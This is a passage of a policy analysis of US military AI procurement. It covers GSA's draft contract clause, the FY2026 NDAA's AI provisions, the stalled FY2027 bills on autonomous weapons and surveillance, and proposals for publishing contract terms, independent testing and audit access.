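GSA held a listening session on July 14 and accepted comments until August 3. It does not appear to have issued a final clause by early December 2026. GSA's notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), leaves open whether the agency will next pursue formal rulemaking or a "deviation", which would let it start using the clause without completing the rulemaking process.

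If finalized, the clause would apply to defense offices that order through GSA, but not to DoD's own contracts or to OTs, including the frontier agreements. An Army office could therefore have the right to test a model it ordered from the GSA schedule but not the same model acquired under an OT.

### Do standard clauses protect the public better?

The case for standard clauses is strongest where buyers have little expertise or bargaining power. Suppose 300 offices order a model, but only 20 have a lawyer who would think to ask for testing rights. Separate negotiations might secure those rights for 20 offices, while a standard clause would secure them for all 300. Offices would still need people to run the tests, but they could share results more easily if their contracts all allowed the same access.

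A government-wide deal spreads bad terms as easily as good ones. If GSA had adopted the March draft, by default the same 300 offices would have had a license that overrode the vendor's limits. A vendor that objected would have had to either persuade each office to change its order or leave the schedule. Under separate agreements, a developer can refuse one dangerous use and keep its other government customers, unless the government punishes it for refusing.

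One clear advantage of standard clauses is that the public can read them before they take effect. Critics found the March license within weeks, and GSA narrowed it in June. Nobody outside the negotiations could comment on the four frontier agreements, and the public saw parts of them only after a lawsuit. GSA would lose much of this advantage if it adopted a substantially different final clause by deviation without another round of comments.

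Testing, data protection and incident reporting suit a standard clause because almost every buyer needs them and an office can add stricter terms. Limits on use depend more on the task. A single permission broad enough for both a benefits office and a military intelligence unit would give the benefits office far more freedom than it needs. GSA could set a few prohibitions for every buyer and let each order add more, including any the vendor proposes. The June revision ties the license to each order's scope of work, but to allow this it would need to state that vendors and agencies may agree on tighter limits.

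## Congress's efforts to set AI contract terms by law

Congress can set terms for the DoD contracts and OTs that GSA's clause would not cover, because a statute can bind the department whatever type of agreement officials sign. Congress usually does this through the annual defense authorization act, one of the few bills it passes every year.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed on December 18, 2025. Many promote faster adoption. Most of the others tell DoD to write its own standards and don't dictate a contract term. The act left the rules for prototype OTs essentially unchanged, and its provisions on commercial buying remove clauses from standard contracts.

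| Section | Duty | Deadline | Effect on OTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | DoD writes a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance | June 16, 2026 | Covers AI from any type of agreement, but adds no contract term by itself |
| 1513 | DoD writes a security framework and applies it to AI contractors | Status update to Congress by June 16, 2026 | Depends on how DoD applies it |
| 1533 | A DoD team writes an assessment framework, and DoD assesses its major AI systems | June 1, 2027 (framework); January 1, 2028 (assessments) | Covers models from OTs, but binds DoD, not the vendor |
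| 1535 | A steering committee reports on advanced AI | January 31, 2027 | None directly |
| 1061 | DoD reports each waiver of its autonomous weapons directive | 30 days after the waiver | Covers weapons from any type of agreement |

### Security rules for AI contractors

Section 1513 comes closest to setting a contract term. It requires DoD to work with industry and academia on a framework that covers insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. DoD must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

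The choice between those two routes matters because a change to the DFARS alone would not cover OTs. DoD could instruct agreements officers to include the same duties in OTs, and that instruction would probably count as "similar action".

Congress also told DoD to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, given Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum. DoD had to send the status update to the defense committees, not the public, so outsiders may not learn which route it prefers until it changes a rule.

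As Courtney describes, Section 1512 calls for a broader policy on threats such as stolen models, leaked data and malicious instructions hidden in prompts. The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules not set by statute. It could not cancel the statutory duty to write this policy, but it could plausibly waive a particular rule that DoD puts in it.

Congress can write flat rules, as it did in Section 1532. That section bars DoD from using or acquiring certain AI systems, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Because the ban covers use as well as purchase, it applies equally to an OT, a standard contract and a free download. But the ban is based on who made a model, and an approved supplier's model can still be unreliable.

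### Assessing the models DoD already uses

Section 1533 addresses reliability by creating a team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures, development documentation and security requirements. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that DoD is considering. Congress set no minimum scores and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

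The duty under section 1533 falls on DoD, so it applies equally to models acquired through other transactions (OTs) and standard contracts. But it gives DoD no new rights against the developer. If the framework calls for documents on how a company trained its model, and the agreement doesn't entitle DoD to them, evaluators will have to ask the company to provide them voluntarily or renegotiate the agreement. Officials signing agreements now could avoid that by including a term that requires the company to cooperate with any section 1533 assessment.

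The provision defines a major system as one with at least 500 DoD users a year. It excludes systems that DoD uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool used by 60 specialists or a prototype still in the laboratory would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

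Timing is another weakness. OpenAI's prototype OT now runs until June 2027, when the framework is due, and DoD has until January 2028 to finish its first assessments. DoD could therefore sign a production award before assessing the model. The office that leads the assessment team also signed the frontier agreements, so the assessments may not be independent of the buyer.

On June 5, 2026, the president ordered DoD and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell eight months before the one for the assessment framework. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how DoD would coordinate the two efforts.

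Section 6602, a separate provision, covers intelligence agencies, several of which belong to DoD. It requires agency heads to track the performance of AI they buy or build, including its safety and lawfulness, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

### Reports to Congress, and what DoD has done

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". Under section 1061, DoD must now tell the defense committees about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long DoD expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

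Earlier acts already required annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029 and a briefing whenever DoD changes the directive. But section 1061 does not require a second notice if DoD expects a waiver to last six months and then extends it for three years. Basumallik and colleagues suggest adding that requirement.

The steering committee under section 1535 has the broadest task. Its senior officials must forecast the development of advanced AI, including systems with human-level general abilities, and propose policies for evaluating and controlling it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. DoD was supposed to set it up by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a briefing on the plans. As of June 30, no public material showed whether DoD had set up the committee.

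There is similarly little public information about the other provisions, so nobody outside government can yet identify a contract that changed because of these provisions. DoD may still have met every deadline, because the act generally requires it to inform committees, not the public.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The fiscal 2026 act passed both chambers by wide margins (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The fiscal 2027 bill has had much more difficulty. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10, 2026, but a motion to end debate on taking it up failed 50 to 46 on July 14 (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Such a motion needs 60 votes.

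The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Republican leaders had arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate text that only a committee had approved. Congress does not appear to have passed a final version by early December, so the AI provisions in both bills are still proposals.

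**Autonomous weapons.** The Senate committee's text would put the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee's text also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology.

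The House bill would give DoD a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify which commander or operator is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. The president's June order had allowed only 90 days to update the directive. Neither bans autonomous weapons.

The Senate text would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

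**Domestic surveillance.** Gillibrand's bill would bar DoD from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee instead relied mainly on a bill from senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which has weaker protections against such surveillance. The Arms Control Association calls the Reed-Coons bill's language less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

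Both bills cover AI incident reporting within DoD. The Senate version would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Unless DoD's agreements also require vendors to report, the repository could miss problems that only the developer sees.

**Usage policies and disclosure.** Neither the Arms Control Association nor Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision in either bill that would protect or override a developer's usage policy, or require DoD to publish its AI agreements. If the final act contains no such provision, Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule will stay in force.

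### How a statute would change "any lawful use"

The Senate text could still affect that rule, because a clause permitting every lawful use would no longer cover uses that Congress made unlawful. A statutory ban would apply to Google's model, OpenAI's model and an open model alike, whatever each company had negotiated. DoD could not avoid the ban by switching suppliers, and the limit on commanders would come from Congress rather than from a developer.

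OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, for example, applies only where another rule requires human control. That rule is now a directive that the secretary can rewrite. If the Senate text became law, only Congress could change the rule, but its standard would remain as vague as it is now.

Duties on DoD would also create work for vendors. To keep records of a system's targeting logic, DoD would have to buy software that logs the relevant data, prompts and outputs. Officials would need to write that requirement into each OT or standard contract. Investigators could then see what a language model had received and recommended, though the log would not fully explain the recommendation.

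Other proposals went further in scope or in what they would ban. One Senate bill, published on GovInfo, applies its duty of human judgment to any AI capability "developed, acquired, or operated" by DoD, which clearly includes OTs. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). In its June *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group ARI asked Congress to give service members the final decision over the use of lethal autonomous weapons, a firmer requirement than the Senate committee's wording.

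### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Bills that have not become law by January 3, when the current Congress ends, will expire. If the fiscal 2027 act is among them, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the new majority will write the first draft.

If Democrats won a Senate majority, Reed, whose bill shaped the Senate text, would normally become chairman of the Armed Services Committee, where he is the senior Democrat. The new majority might restore the stronger surveillance language that the committee did not adopt. It would still need Republican votes to end debate, and the president could veto the result.

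However, committees can investigate without passing a law. Their new leaders could demand the full text of the frontier and classified-network agreements, question officials about testing and ask GAO to audit the contracts. They would also receive the steering committee's report four weeks after taking control. These inquiries can reveal that a clause is missing and embarrass DoD into adding it, but the clause itself must come from an agreement, a regulation or a statute.

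### Publishing the terms

Outside Congress, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026) makes the most detailed case against DoD's current buying methods. The March report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that OTs and commercial contracts let AI companies avoid protections against waste, while secrecy hides the results from Congress and the public.

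They are partly concerned about price. Companies that sell "commercial" items do not have to certify their cost data, and the definition covers military products "of a type" that civilians customarily use. Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after DoD classified the engine as commercial. DoD has applied the same exemption to purchases of Anduril's autonomous drone boats. Requiring certified cost data again would help officials judge whether a price is fair, but not whether a model is safe. The accounting burden could also deter the companies that OTs are meant to attract.

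Secrecy affects oversight more directly. DoD keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. A 2024 national security memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI but did not require them to give the list to Congress.

Congress could require DoD to publish the testing, audit and use clauses of every AI agreement, including OTs, soon after signing. The public would no longer depend on lawsuits and company blog posts to learn the terms, and other agreements officers could copy good clauses. Disclosure would not improve a weak clause or show whether anyone had followed the terms.

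DoD needs to keep some contract terms secret because a clause can reveal a mission or a weakness in a network. The waiver notices under section 1061 are a workable template, with the main facts in an unclassified document and the rest in a classified annex. Commercial secrecy is harder to address because a developer might grant DoD an unusual right to inspect its model only if the right stays secret, so that other customers don't ask for the same.

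### Independent tests before production

The production shortcut in section 4022 requires a company to complete its prototype, but not to pass an independent test. Congress could require such a test on the version DoD intends to buy. Vague success criteria in the prototype OT would then matter much less. Changes made to a model after the award would still go untested unless the law also required new tests after major updates.

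DoD's own experience supports independent testing. The Defense Innovation Unit asked vendors to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. In a 2022 review cited by Toh and Ayoub, it reported that companies often left out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. DoD lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In a later Navy exercise, drone boats from one company had trouble working with control software from another, and the Navy halted operations for safety. Tests that each company ran on its own product might not have revealed a fault in how the two worked together.

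The Senate text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office test covered systems. Hegseth has halved that office's staff and ended its contractor support, and DoD's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. The office already oversees 268 weapon systems. If Congress adds AI systems to that workload without adding money or staff, the testing requirement will either delay purchases or become a formality.

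Opponents of new testing rules worry that the rules will cause delays. Major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO, and an AI model can become outdated in months. But GAO doesn't blame early testing for the delays. It found that successful commercial companies reassess a product at least every six months and hold off on their largest investments until they have validated a basic version. In April 2026, the Space Force canceled new control software for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. A demanding test before the largest payments might have stopped that program much sooner.

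The objection is stronger for frequent software updates. If every new model needed a three-month review, DoD would always be using an old one. Congress could require the full independent test before a production award and before any use in weapons, but let offices rerun a shorter set of automated tests for ordinary updates.

To reduce duplication, Courtney proposes a certification with several levels of assurance that all the military services would accept. He also proposes an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that would help officials find every product affected by a compromised dataset or model. Officials could not use the list to predict how a model would behave on a new task.

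### Audit access and public reporting

Congress could also remove the exemption that keeps GAO from examining the records of companies new to government audits. GAO could then compare what DoD paid for with what a developer delivered. It still could not test the model without a separate right to run it, and the lack of that right is the larger gap in oversight.

Some companies might respond by leaving the defense market, since some already find DoD an unattractive customer. But the best-known conflicts over military AI, Google's exit from Project Maven and Anthropic's dispute with DoD, had other causes, so neither shows how developers would react to an audit clause. Companies that never bid also leave no record of their reasons. Congress could reduce the risk of companies leaving by giving auditors access to test results, incident logs and invoices for the DoD work, but not to a company's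 general accounts.

Regular public reports would give Congress and voters an overview of the program. DoD could publish how many AI systems it had tested, how many failures it had recorded and how many waivers it had granted, with classified details in an annex. The incident repository in the Senate bill could supply some of these figures. The totals would reveal a testing backlog, but readers would learn little from a count of 40 failures unless they also knew how often people used the systems and how serious the errors were. Reporting also would not give anyone a remedy. Toh and Ayoub note that DoD's autonomous weapons directive does not say who is accountable when such a weapon causes unlawful harm.

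### Rules that age faster than models

A statute that set a 2 percent error limit or named today's best benchmark could soon be useless. Congress mostly avoided this problem in the 2026 act by telling DoD to write standards, which meant accepting long deadlines and vague terms. Toh and Ayoub want more precision on weapons, including a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing. Such a rule should remain useful for a fairly long time because it describes what people must do and doesn't depend on a particular kind of model.

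Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause that would end the more technical rules after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. Lawmakers would then have to revisit rules that DoD found unworkable. But they would also have to pass a renewal on time, and a useful protection could lapse because of an unrelated dispute, as the trouble over the fiscal 2027 bill shows. Congress could instead keep the basic duty to test permanent and let only the technical details expire.
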